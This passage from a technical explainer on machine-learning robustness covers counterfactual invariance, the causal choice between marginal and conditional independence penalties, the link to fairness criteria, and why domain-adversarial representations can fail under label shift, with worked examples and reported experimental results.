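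It follows that if Z affects every variable in the input, then for almost all such models only a constant prediction is counterfactually invariant. For many practical problems, this matters less than it seems to. A classifier that changes one prediction in a million fails the definition, but few developers would mind. Real mechanisms are also not chosen at random from all possible ones. For example, moving a duck to another background may leave most of the duck's pixels unchanged. The result matters more when Z acts through many channels at once, as race and gender do.

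Kusner and colleagues faced this problem when predicting first-year grades from the records of 21,790 law students. They considered both the entrance-test scores and the earlier grades to be affected by race and sex, which left no observed variable to use. One of their solutions was to assume that each score is the sum of an amount that depends on race and sex and a personal remainder that doesn't, and to predict from the remainders. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything. This loss of accuracy is modest, but the method relies on the strong assumption that a change of race or sex would shift everyone's score by a fixed amount, as in the perfect-correlation case of the test-score example. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

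*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes another method, which computes one representation for the actual person and one for a modelled counterfactual version, then averages them before predicting. If the counterfactual model is right, the average is the same whichever version is real, so the prediction is invariant by construction.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

The same distinction applies to what counts as a spurious feature. Gardner et al. (2021) proposed that, in language tasks, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because context can always change what the word contributes. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) contrasts this with a causal view, in which a correlation is spurious if the feature predicts the label but changing the feature would not change the label.

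Suppose that 90% of restaurant reviews about pizza are positive and 90% of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" is informative about sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change the sentiment, so it is spurious in both senses. Now consider a verbal version of the XOR example, with four equally common sentences: "The pizza was delicious", "The pizza was not delicious", "The pizza was disappointing" and "The pizza was not disappointing". "Not" appears in one of the two positive sentences and one of the two negative ones, so it is uninformative by itself, but adding or removing it always reverses the sentiment.

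Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that are informative even though the true label doesn't respond to them. Finding them requires knowledge of the task, because the correlations alone don't distinguish "pizza" from "delicious".

His analysis raises a problem for using the negation words in MultiNLI as Z, which researchers often do. Adding "not" to a sentence can make it contradict another sentence. A classifier that was invariant to negation would get such pairs wrong, and so would one whose representation contained no information about it. People presumably want a model that uses negation for its meaning and not as a shortcut, but neither independence nor counterfactual invariance describes that.

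### What a counterfactual test requires

Shpitser and Pearl (2012) explain in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that no experiment can both give the same person a treatment and withhold it. Even unlimited experiments therefore cannot determine the joint distribution of a person's outcomes under both conditions without an extra assumption such as monotonicity. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) accordingly treats monotonicity as an assumption that researchers make based on their knowledge of the subject.

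Classifiers are easier to study than people in one respect, because a developer can run a frozen classifier on any number of versions of an input. But she doesn't know what the version with the feature changed should contain.

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) analyses when an experimenter can get around this by changing only what a later step perceives. In its example, a system issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage, and auditors suspect that it penalises certain colours of car. They can recolour a blue car red in the video and see whether the system's decision changes. This tests the direct effect of colour on the decision, but it doesn't show what would have happened had the car really been red, because other drivers might have reacted differently and changed its speed. Similarly, changing the name on a job application leaves the applicant's schools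 and previous jobs the same, though these might also have been different had the applicant come from a different background.

Before running a perturbation test, someone has to decide which effects of Z the classifier should ignore, and then check that the edit changes all of them and nothing else. Word swaps often fail this check. Chen and colleagues warn that a list of gendered words may be incomplete, that other words can still signal gender, and that swapping can produce nonsensical sentences. Their word-count model passed the swap test perfectly, but the test could not show whether the remaining gap between men and women came from subtler signs of gender or from real differences between the careers in the biographies.

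## How does the causal structure decide which independence to impose?

Veitch and colleagues showed that the right choice between marginal and conditional invariance depends on how the data were generated, in particular whether the input causes the label or the reverse. A predictor that ignores Z satisfies marginal invariance in some problems and conditional invariance in others, so imposing the wrong one penalises the predictor the developer wants.

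### Three parts of the input

Veitch and colleagues divide the input X into three parts according to their causal links with Z and the label Y. The Z-free part is whatever Z does not affect. The Y-free part has no causal link with Y, though Z may affect it. The shared part has causal links with both.

In their first example, the task is to predict from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. A remark about sizing that the reviewer would have made in any mood belongs to the Z-free part. The word "great" belongs to the Y-free part if readers ignore it when they vote. The shared part matters if enthusiastic reviewers write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful.

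The division is useful even if nobody identifies these parts in real text, because a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the Z-free part. Veitch and colleagues worked out how the Z-free part relates to Z and Y, and any invariant predictor must therefore relate to Z and Y in the same way.

### The causal and anti-causal graphs

Readers vote after reading, so in the first example the text causes the label. This is prediction in the causal direction, with these arrows from cause to effect:

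Z → Y-free part

Z → shared part → Y

Z-free part → Y

The second example is to predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, where Z is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text, so the label causes the input. This is anti-causal prediction:

Z → Y-free part

Z → shared part ← Y

Y → Z-free part

Here, replacing the name of a comedy actor with that of an actor known for romances should not change the predicted rating.

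In both graphs, Y and Z may also be correlated for reasons unrelated to the text. One reason is confounding, where a common cause affects both. For example, book buyers might write more positive reviews than clothes buyers and also click "helpful" more readily. Another is selection, where Y and Z both influence which examples enter the dataset. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will appear to go with high ratings. These correlations lead an ordinary classifier to use the Y-free part of the text as a clue to Z, and Z as a clue to Y.

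### Which independence follows from which graph

Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy the following conditions.

| How the data arose | Condition |
|---|---|
| Input causes label, possible confounding, no selection | Marginal: Ŷ ⊥ Z |
| Input causes label, possible selection, no confounding, purely spurious correlation | Conditional: Ŷ ⊥ Z given Y |
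| Label causes input, with confounding, selection or both | Conditional: Ŷ ⊥ Z given Y |

"Purely spurious" means that once Z and the Z-free part of the input are known, the rest of the input doesn't help predict Y. The theorem doesn't cover the causal direction when confounding and selection occur together.

A small example shows why the first row requires marginal invariance. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and about books, and the other half are negative and about clothes. Half of each kind are detailed. A review gets helpful votes if it is detailed or about a book. A predictor that labels detailed reviews "helpful" does not use sentiment. It predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it satisfies marginal invariance. Among the reviews that got votes, every negative one is detailed, because clothing reviews need detail to get votes, but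 only half of the positive ones are. The predictor therefore violates conditional invariance, and a conditional penalty would push the model away from it. In general, two unrelated causes become correlated among cases with the same effect.

The reverse holds in the anti-causal direction, much as it did for the shape rule in Colored MNIST. If comedies get higher ratings than horror films, words such as "superb" will be more common in reviews of comedies, even if reviewers use them the same way for every genre. Among reviews with the same rating, though, these words carry no information about genre, so a predictor based on them satisfies only conditional invariance.

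Under selection in the causal direction, Y also links the Z-free part to Z, and holding Y fixed removes that link. But Z also affects Y through the shared part, so holding Y fixed would create a new correlation between Z and the Z-free part, as in the book example. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the correlation between Y and Z to be purely spurious.

To use the theorem, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel distance between two distributions. For binary Y and Z, the penalties are

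marginal: MMD(Ŷ when Z = 0, Ŷ when Z = 1)

conditional: the same distance among examples with Y = 0, plus the same distance among examples with Y = 1.

Other ways of enforcing independence, including adversaries, would work in principle. The causal graph determines whether an adversary should receive the true label as an input.

These conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but don't guarantee it, as Fawkes and Evans showed. The graphs are also restrictive, because they assume that only Y links the Z-free part to Z. The review example arguably breaks this assumption, because whether the product is a book affects sentiment and votes, but surely affects the text too. The topic of the review would then correlate with sentiment without being affected by it, and a marginal penalty would remove the topic too. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards more than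 it needs to in such cases.

### Is the invariant predictor the best one in a new domain?

Suppose a new domain has the same causal links and label frequencies as the training domain, but different confounding or selection. For example, books might be rare in the training domain and common in the new one. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss in the training domain also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in the new domain. The result covers squared error and cross-entropy loss.

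The anti-causal graph needs no further conditions. Suppose "superb" appears in 60% of positive film reviews and 10% of negative ones, whatever the genre. If half of all reviews are positive, a review containing the word is positive with probability 0.30/0.35, or 86%. This probability stays the same if comedies become less popular with reviewers and horror films more so, as long as half of all reviews are still positive. If only 20% are positive, it falls to 60%, which is why the theorem requires the label frequencies to stay the same.

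In the causal direction, the correlation must be purely spurious. If there is confounding, the common cause must also add to the label separately from the text. Suppose instead that detail makes book reviews more helpful and clothing reviews less helpful. The relationship between detail and votes would then depend on the share of books, and a predictor trained mostly on clothing reviews would learn the wrong rule for books.

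Even when the theorem applies, a predictor that isn't invariant may be better in every domain. Veitch and colleagues give an abstract counterexample, which film reviews can illustrate. Suppose reviewers use "hilarious" if and only if the film is a good comedy, and the classifier sees only whether this word is present. Changing a good comedy into a good drama would remove the word, so an invariant predictor must ignore it and always give the same answer. If half the films are good, this predictor is 50% accurate. A rule that labels a film good if the review contains "hilarious" and bad otherwise is correct for 50% of films plus the share that are good comedies, so it is never worse than the invariant predictor, however ratings and genres are correlated. Counterfactual invariance excludes this rule because the word belongs to the shared part of the input.

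The invariant predictor has the best worst-case loss if the correlation is purely spurious, the shared part adds no information beyond the Z-free part and Z, and every value of Z occurs with more than one label. Any predictor that does better by using the Y-free part when Y and Z are positively correlated will then do worse when the correlation reverses, and the theorem allows a domain where it is reversed.

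### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT with each penalty at a range of strengths. Their first dataset used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, labelled by whether the star rating was high or low. They set Z by a coin toss for each review, then attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words, so that "the" might become "thexxxxx". They selected reviews so that Y and Z agreed in only 30% of the training data. Swapping the suffixes produces an exact counterfactual, which is rarely possible with real text.

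The rating causes the text here, so the theory favours the conditional penalty. Swapping the suffixes flipped as few as 1.4% of predictions with this penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also greatly reduced accuracy. Some loss was inevitable because, with balanced labels and 30% agreement, no prediction that is independent of Z can be more than 80% accurate, and the better models in this experiment were about 84% to 87% accurate. The 80% limit follows from the same reasoning as the 60% limit in the earlier 90% example.

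They then used real sentiment as Z, with the star rating as a proxy for it. The label was whether the product had the category tag "Clothing" in the anti-causal task, and whether the review had received many helpful votes in the causal task. They again made Y and Z agree in 30% of training examples. In the causal task, they did this by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so the link between sentiment and the label was partly artificial. They tested the models by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa.

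In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to these edits. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was with no penalty, so penalising the wrong dependence can increase the behaviour the developer wants to reduce. The increase was small in absolute terms, since the average change in predicted probability was roughly 3 to 4 percentage points for all models in that task.

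To test domain shift, Veitch and colleagues varied the agreement between Y and Z in the test data up to 80%. Models without a penalty became steadily less accurate as the correlation reversed, and in the causal task they were worse than chance at 80% agreement. Models with the matching penalty were more accurate in the shifted domains but somewhat less accurate in the training domain, where they no longer benefited from sentiment.

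The last test used MultiNLI, with negation words as Z. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. The conditional penalty substantially improved worst-group accuracy and slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty gave no improvement. When the penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every input and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

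The MultiNLI result has not held up well with another model. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) compared several methods on TinyBERT, a smaller language model. Worst-group accuracy was 61.6% with ordinary training, 62.7% with the conditional MMD penalty and 35.6% with adversarial training. The paper's own penalty reached 76.0%. It imposes the same conditional independence as the MMD penalty but measures it differently, by testing whether pairs of examples with similar labels and different values of Z also have different predictions. So choosing the right independence is not enough if the penalty enforces it poorly.

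### Other causal structures

Neither of the two graphs has an arrow from Y to Z, but such links are common. A collapsed lung leads doctors to insert a chest tube, which then appears in the X-ray. In Colored MNIST, the label determines the colour. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) includes this case in a more general analysis of prediction in the causal direction. If Y causes Z, or if selection links them, the features that cause Y are independent of Z given Y. If Y and Z are linked by a common cause, these features are marginally independent of Z. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence condition holds for every kind of link, so a method that always imposes the same condition must fail on some datasets.

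They tested this on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys, with lighting as Z and a causal link from toy type to lighting. The training data came from several domains, each with different toys, and the table shows accuracy in an unseen domain.

| Condition imposed on the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| Independent of lighting within each domain | 76.2% |
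| Independent of lighting given the label | 79.7% |
| Independent of lighting given the label, within each domain | 85.4% |

The last condition is the correct one for this dataset because different domains contain different toys, so the toys' features depend on the domain. Even the wrong conditions did better than ERM here, but they were fragile. When Kaur and colleagues strengthened an incorrect penalty, accuracy fell below 40%.

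On Colored MNIST, hiding the domain with DANN gave 20.7% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 30.9% for ERM. Making the model independent of colour, given the label and the domain, gave 70.4%, close to the 75% that a perfect shape rule would score. Only the last method received colour labels, so this isn't a fair comparison of algorithms, but it confirms that a developer has to choose correctly both which variable to hide and what to condition on.

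Kaur and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes learn the type of link from data, if there are several domains, every relevant attribute is recorded and the useful features have the same distribution in each domain. For instance, if the label is independent of the domain given Z, the link is selection. When the useful features vary between domains, a developer cannot distinguish the three types from the data and has to rely on knowledge of the subject.

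Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, extended the approach to any known causal graph in which the right variables are recorded. Let W be the other variables whose observed values the counterfactual should take into account, such as a person's education and job. Let S be a set of variables that accounts for all non-causal correlation between (Z, W) and Y. They prove that if

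Ŷ ⊥ (Z, W) given S,

then the predictor is counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues gave conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy, whereas this one is sufficient. It does not contradict Fawkes and Evans, because Quinzan and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which changing Z must leave the distribution of predictions unchanged among people with the same observed values. They also assume that the random influences on each variable in W can be recovered from the observed data, as they can when noise is simply added to a variable.

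The condition can be very demanding. In an experiment on the Adult income data, Z was age and gender, W included marital status, education and work, and S was race and nationality. A deterministic predictor that uses only these variables can satisfy the condition exactly only by ignoring everything except race and nationality, an odd result for a method meant to improve fairness. In practice, Quinzan and colleagues add the condition as a penalty and let the developer choose how much accuracy to give up. They also tested their method on small synthetic versions of the two original graphs, with a hidden common cause that violated their assumptions. On the causal graph, it did about as well as the method of Veitch and colleagues. On the anti-causal graph, it was more invariant at the stronger penalty setting but less accurate.

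Kavak and colleagues find that conditional invariance is appropriate for a wide range of anti-causal graphs, including those where Y affects Z. They prove that it removes the effects of Z on the distribution of predictions if the developer has recorded every variable responsible for the unwanted correlation. Each value of Z must also occur with each label. If no waterbird in the data appears on land, no penalty of this kind can separate the bird from the background.

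### Which fairness criterion matches counterfactual fairness?

When Z is a protected attribute, the theorem of Veitch and colleagues implies that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity (marginal invariance) in some problems and equalised odds (conditional invariance) in others. They leave open whether choosing a fairness criterion this way is ethically sound.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, worked out the matching criterion for three ways in which data can be biased:

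- With measurement error, Z affects the recorded label but not the true one. For example, race may affect whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it. The matching criterion is demographic parity.
- With selection on the label, Y and Z both affect who enters the data. Sick people and wealthy people may both be more likely to have laboratory tests, for instance. The matching criterion is equalised odds.
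- With selection on the predictors, X and Z affect who enters the data, as when a bank's customers differ from the public in both their finances and their demographics. The matching criterion is calibration, which requires that among people who receive the same prediction, the label is equally common in each group.

Neither a marginal nor a conditional penalty would be right for the third case. Selection makes the Z-free part of the input correlate with Z, a correlation that the graphs of Veitch and colleagues rule out.

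Anthis and Veitch tested this by adding a simulated protected attribute and each bias in turn to the Adult data. They built a counterfactually fair predictor by training a model on X and Z, then averaging its predictions for each person under both values of Z. This gives a fair predictor if the correlation is purely spurious. The table shows how far the predictor was from satisfying each criterion, in percentage points.

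| Bias | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.05 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each case, the predictor nearly satisfied the matching criterion and missed the others by a wide margin. With measurement error, it was less accurate than an ordinary model on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). Some of the apparent loss of accuracy from imposing fairness therefore came from scoring the models on biased data. With selection on the predictors, the two models were almost equally accurate on unbiased data.

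Anthis and Veitch describe each match as an equivalence, so satisfying the criterion would also guarantee counterfactual fairness. That guarantee depends on faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects don't exactly cancel. The earlier XOR predictor violates it, since changing Z flips every prediction while the group averages stay equal. Faithfulness may be reasonable for a natural process, but it's harder to defend for a model trained to remove group differences, because cancelling effects are one way to remove them.

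Equalised odds has a more direct benefit in anti-causal problems. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of waterbirds on water and 10% of those on land. If the mix of backgrounds changes, it will still miss 10% of waterbirds overall. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) develops this connection and finds that, conversely, methods that train accurate predictors to have the same loss across such shifts produce predictors that approximately satisfy equalised odds.

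### Features that the label depends on

All these methods assume that a good prediction should not depend on Z, but many features that researchers call spurious are part of what a sentence means. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to distinguish these features from irrelevant ones. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

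A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to sentiment. Negation is often necessary but not sufficient for a contradiction between two sentences. If one says that a sum of money grows over time and the other says that it "will not grow", nobody could tell that they contradict each other without knowing whether "not" is there. Yet adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence doesn't usually produce a contradiction.

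Joshi and colleagues compared the effects of removing an irrelevant feature and a necessary one from RoBERTa's representations of MultiNLI pairs. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks they added to some examples. The necessary feature was word overlap, meaning how many of the second sentence's words also appear in the first. They balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label, then applied iterative null-space projection (INLP). Removing the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy. Removing word overlap took around 300 rounds, and accuracy on the hardest group of examples dropped sharply as the overlap information disappeared. Removing hundreds of directions might do some damage by itself, but the result fits their explanation that a model combines a necessary feature with others and loses the combination when it loses the feature.

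The causal structure also affects how to interpret leakage. Balancing the training data made exclamation marks much harder to extract from the representation, but word overlap remained as easy to extract as before. A model that handles "not good" correctly has to represent "not" in some form, so a necessary feature will leak even from a good model.

Perturbation tests are misleading for necessary features too, because changing the feature often changes the right answer. Researchers can instead keep the feature fixed and vary the rest of the sentence, but the result depends on what they change. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs that shared many words but where the second sentence did not follow from the first. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MultiNLI but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs also require grammatical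 knowledge that MultiNLI rarely tests, such as the passive voice, so overlap alone may not explain the gap.

Requiring conditional invariance of the predictions is less restrictive than removing Z from the representation. A classifier that always gives the correct label satisfies Ŷ ⊥ Z given Y, because its prediction is the same for all examples with the same label. It can still use negation as much as it needs to, which may be why a conditional penalty could help on MultiNLI even though negation is necessary there.

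## Why can a perfectly invariant representation fail in a new domain?

Suppose Z is the domain and adversarial training works perfectly, so the representation R has the same distribution in the source and target domains. The classifier may still get every target example wrong, even if it makes no mistakes on the source. The theory behind domain-adversarial training allows for this because it includes a quantity that nobody can measure without target labels.

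### The bound behind domain-adversarial training

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every yes-or-no classifier c in a chosen family satisfies

err_T(c) ≤ err_S(c) + D + J.

err_S and err_T are the error rates in the source and target domains. The divergence D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees in one domain and how often it disagrees in the other. The best joint error J is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. With finite samples, the bound has another term that shrinks as the amount of unlabelled data grows.

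To prove the bound, let c* be the classifier that achieves J. In the target domain, c's error rate is at most c*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most D higher in the target than in the source. In the source, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most err_S(c) + err_S(c*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 5%, D is 10 percentage points and J is 3 points, the target error is at most 18%.

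A developer can measure the source error directly and estimate D from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell the domains apart, which is roughly what the adversary does in DANN, the domain-adversarial network. Only J requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues treat J as a property of the problem. If no classifier does well in both domains, we shouldn't expect to learn a good target classifier from source labels alone.

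This is reasonable while the inputs stay fixed, but DANN changes the representation, so J depends on what the encoder has kept. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that fixing an encoder can only raise J or leave it unchanged. Every classifier built on R is also a classifier of the original input, so fixing R narrows the choice of classifiers. This can also only lower D or leave it unchanged. DANN therefore pushes down the first two terms and may push up the third without the increase showing in the training loss.

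### An alignment that reverses the labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which J goes from its best possible value to a useless one. The input is a single number x. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and have label 1 if x is above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and have label 1 if x is below 1½. The rule "answer 1 if x is between −½ and 1½" is always right in both domains, so J = 0.

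Now let the encoder add 1 to source inputs and subtract 1 from target inputs. R is then uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, so no adversary can identify the domain from R better than by guessing. But source examples have label 1 when R is above ½, while target examples have label 1 when R is below ½. Any label a head predicts for a given R is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. Every head's source and target error rates sum to 1, so a head with no source errors gets every target example wrong.

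A different encoder would have worked. It also adds 1 to source inputs, but maps each target input x to 2 − x. The table shows how both encoders map four inputs.

| Input | Domain | Label | R if the encoder shifts the target | R if it reflects the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | Source | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | Source | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | Target | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 | Target | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

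Both encoders align the domains exactly and allow zero source error, so they score the same on DANN's objective. But one gives 0% accuracy in the target domain and the other gives 100%. A developer can't determine which one she has without target labels or some assumption about how the domains correspond.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that replaces J with the difference between the domains' labelling rules, meaning how often the right answer for a given R differs between them. This version makes it easier to see that matching the distribution of R is enough only if each value of R also has the same right answer in both domains.

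### Lost information and missing overlap

The encoder in that example treats source and target inputs differently. Johansson and colleagues show that the choice of which feature to keep can alone cause the same failure. Their inputs have two features, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when b is positive. The two features always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain.

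Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both domains, so R = a and R = b are both perfectly invariant. Both also allow perfect accuracy in the source domain, since "a is negative" and "b is positive" pick out the same source examples. In the target domain, the rule based on b is always right and the rule based on a is always wrong. This is an extreme version of the cow photographs example, with b as the animal's shape and a as the background.

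The original inputs satisfied covariate shift, the common assumption that an input has the same label probabilities in every domain. The encoder broke this assumption by discarding b, because the assumption does not hold for a alone. However, the example is hard for any method, because source and target inputs occupy different regions. The source has no examples where a and b have the same sign, so it provides no labels for that case.

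If the source data do cover the region where target inputs fall, and covariate shift holds, alignment isn't needed at all. A developer can train on source examples and give more weight to those that are more common in the target domain. Johansson and colleagues combine this idea with representation learning in a bound of their own:

target error ≤ reweighted source error + lack of overlap in R + information lost by the encoder.

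Only the first two terms can be estimated without target labels. The last term is zero if the encoder is one-to-one, but such an encoder can't create overlap that the inputs lacked. An encoder has to merge some inputs to bring separate domains together, and the distinctions it drops may matter more in the target domain than in the source. As a partial safeguard, Johansson and colleagues suggest training R so that X can be reconstructed from it.

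Adaptation can succeed even when the domains don't overlap. One of DANN's early successes was adapting from plain MNIST digits to digits blended into colour photographs, although the two sets have essentially no images in common. A good invariant representation evidently existed and training got fairly close to it, but none of these bounds would have predicted that from the available data.

### When the labels are more common in one domain

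So far, both labels have been equally common in both domains. When label frequencies differ between domains, which is called label shift, some error is unavoidable with an invariant representation. This follows from the argument used earlier to show that predictions independent of Z can be at most 60% accurate.

Suppose 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples have the label 1. If R has the same distribution in both domains, any head predicts 1 for the same share t of each. As before, its source error is then at least |0.5 − t| and its target error at least |0.9 − t|, so

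err_S + err_T ≥ |0.5 − t| + |0.9 − t| ≥ 0.4.

The source and target errors sum to at least 40 percentage points, so at least one of them is 20 points or more. A head with no source errors has t = 0.5 and is wrong on at least 40% of target examples, while always answering 1 would be wrong on only 10% of them.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this limit for demographic groups, and the same proof works for domains. The limit weakens gradually as alignment gets worse. If the share of 1s the head predicts differs by 10 points between the two domains, the errors must still sum to at least 30 points.

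The bound that Zhao and colleagues derived for domains uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which an ideal adversary leads the encoder to minimise. With JS for this divergence in bits, it is

err_S + err_T ≥ ½ (√JS(labels) − √JS(R))²,

provided the labels differ between domains at least as much as R does. For label rates of 50% and 90%, JS(labels) is 0.147. With perfect alignment JS(R) is zero, so the bound gives 0.073, or about 7 points. That is correct but much weaker than the 40 points from simply counting predictions. For the example with reversed labels it gives zero, although the errors there sum to 100 points, because label frequencies are only one of the things that can go wrong.

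Zhao and colleagues note that the limit still applies when the two domains have separate encoders. It also applies when the adversary receives the head's predictions along with R, as in conditional adversarial domain adaptation. If the adversary can't use the predictions to distinguish the domains, the head must still predict each label equally often in both.

### What happens during training

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN on pairs of digit datasets drawn from MNIST, USPS (digits from US mail) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In all four adaptation tasks they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly and peaked within about ten iterations. It then gradually fell while source accuracy kept rising, so a developer without target labels would not have seen the decline.

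The theory predicts a decline like this, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Label frequencies differ only moderately between the original digit datasets, and adversarial training can also get worse because it becomes unstable or matches the wrong classes.

Johansson and colleagues tested DANN under varying amounts of label shift. The source was MNIST, and the target was a copy of MNIST from which they removed more and more digit classes. Ordinary training should do well in this setting, because the source contains every kind of image in the target. DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed classes. When the target was instead MNIST digits overlaid on photographs, DANN helped under small label shifts, but as the shift grew it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

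They then froze DANN's encoder and trained a new head with target labels. The new head was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on target labels, so R still contained the information needed to recognise the target digits. The original head failed because the encoder mapped target digits to parts of R that the head had learned to label as other digits. Similarly, in the example with reversed labels, a head trained on the target labels would be perfect. A test of whether R still predicts the label within each domain would therefore miss the problem.

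### Correcting for label shift

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* by changing what the encoder has to match. Their condition, generalised label shift, requires R to have the same distribution in both domains among examples with the same label, which is conditional invariance with the domain as Z. A representation that equals the correct label satisfies this condition even when label frequencies differ between the domains.

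The target has no labels, so the method can't match each class separately. Instead, it weights each source example by its label's frequency in the target divided by that label's frequency in the source. If label 1 makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, source examples labelled 1 get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and those labelled 0 get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Label 1 then makes up 90% of the weighted source data, as it does in the target, so the adversary can no longer use label frequencies to identify the domain.

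The weights depend on the target's label frequencies, which the method infers from the classifier's own predictions. Suppose the classifier predicts 1 for 80% of source examples labelled 1 and for 10% of those labelled 0. Under generalised label shift, these rates are the same in the target. If it predicts 1 for 73% of target examples, the share p with label 1 satisfies

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.73,

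which gives p = 0.9. With many classes, this becomes a system of equations involving the classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often it gives each answer for each true label. Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve it approximately after every pass through the data and update the weights gradually.

If R satisfies generalised label shift, the classifier's source and target error rates sum to at most twice its error rate on its worst source class. If the classifier is at least 95% accurate on every source class, that sum is therefore at most 10 percentage points.

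The guarantee requires strong assumptions. Every label must occur in the source, and the confusion matrix must be invertible, which rules out a classifier that gives the same mix of answers for different labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the weighted distributions produces generalised label shift if R separates the classes into distinct regions and each class occupies the same region in both domains. Matching may fail to produce it when the classes swap regions between domains, as they do in the example with reversed labels. The labels in that example are balanced, so the correct weights are all 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DANN. The method is also somewhat circular, because the weight estimates are reliable only if R already satisfies the condition that the weights are meant to produce.

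In experiments, the correction worked well when the source and target domains had different label distributions. The researchers created this label shift by keeping only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. VisDA tests transfer from synthetic to real images, and Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles. The table shows average accuracy on the target domain.

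| Data | Source only | DANN | Reweighted DANN | With true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, added label shift | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, added label shift | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, added label shift | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Adding label shift to Office-Home removed almost all of DANN's advantage over source-only training, and reweighting restored much of it. Reweighted DANN also beat the original on all 100 digit tasks with different mixtures of classes, and the gain tended to grow with the difference in label frequencies.

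These are the best test accuracies reached at any point in training. A developer couldn't choose that point without target labels, so all of the adapted models would probably do somewhat worse in practice. Reporting the best accuracy especially favours plain DANN, because it leaves out DANN's later decline. On the digits with added label shift, DANN's accuracy again fell after a few passes through the data, while the reweighted version kept improving. Reweighting only the adversary's loss, using the true weights, raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%. This is stronger evidence than the original digit experiments provided that label shift causes at least part of the decline.

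### When nobody has seen the new domain

Reweighting and DANN need unlabelled data from the target domain. Domain generalisation provides none, so alignment covers only the training domains. The Ben-David bound still applies to the new domain, but D is now unknown, as J already was.

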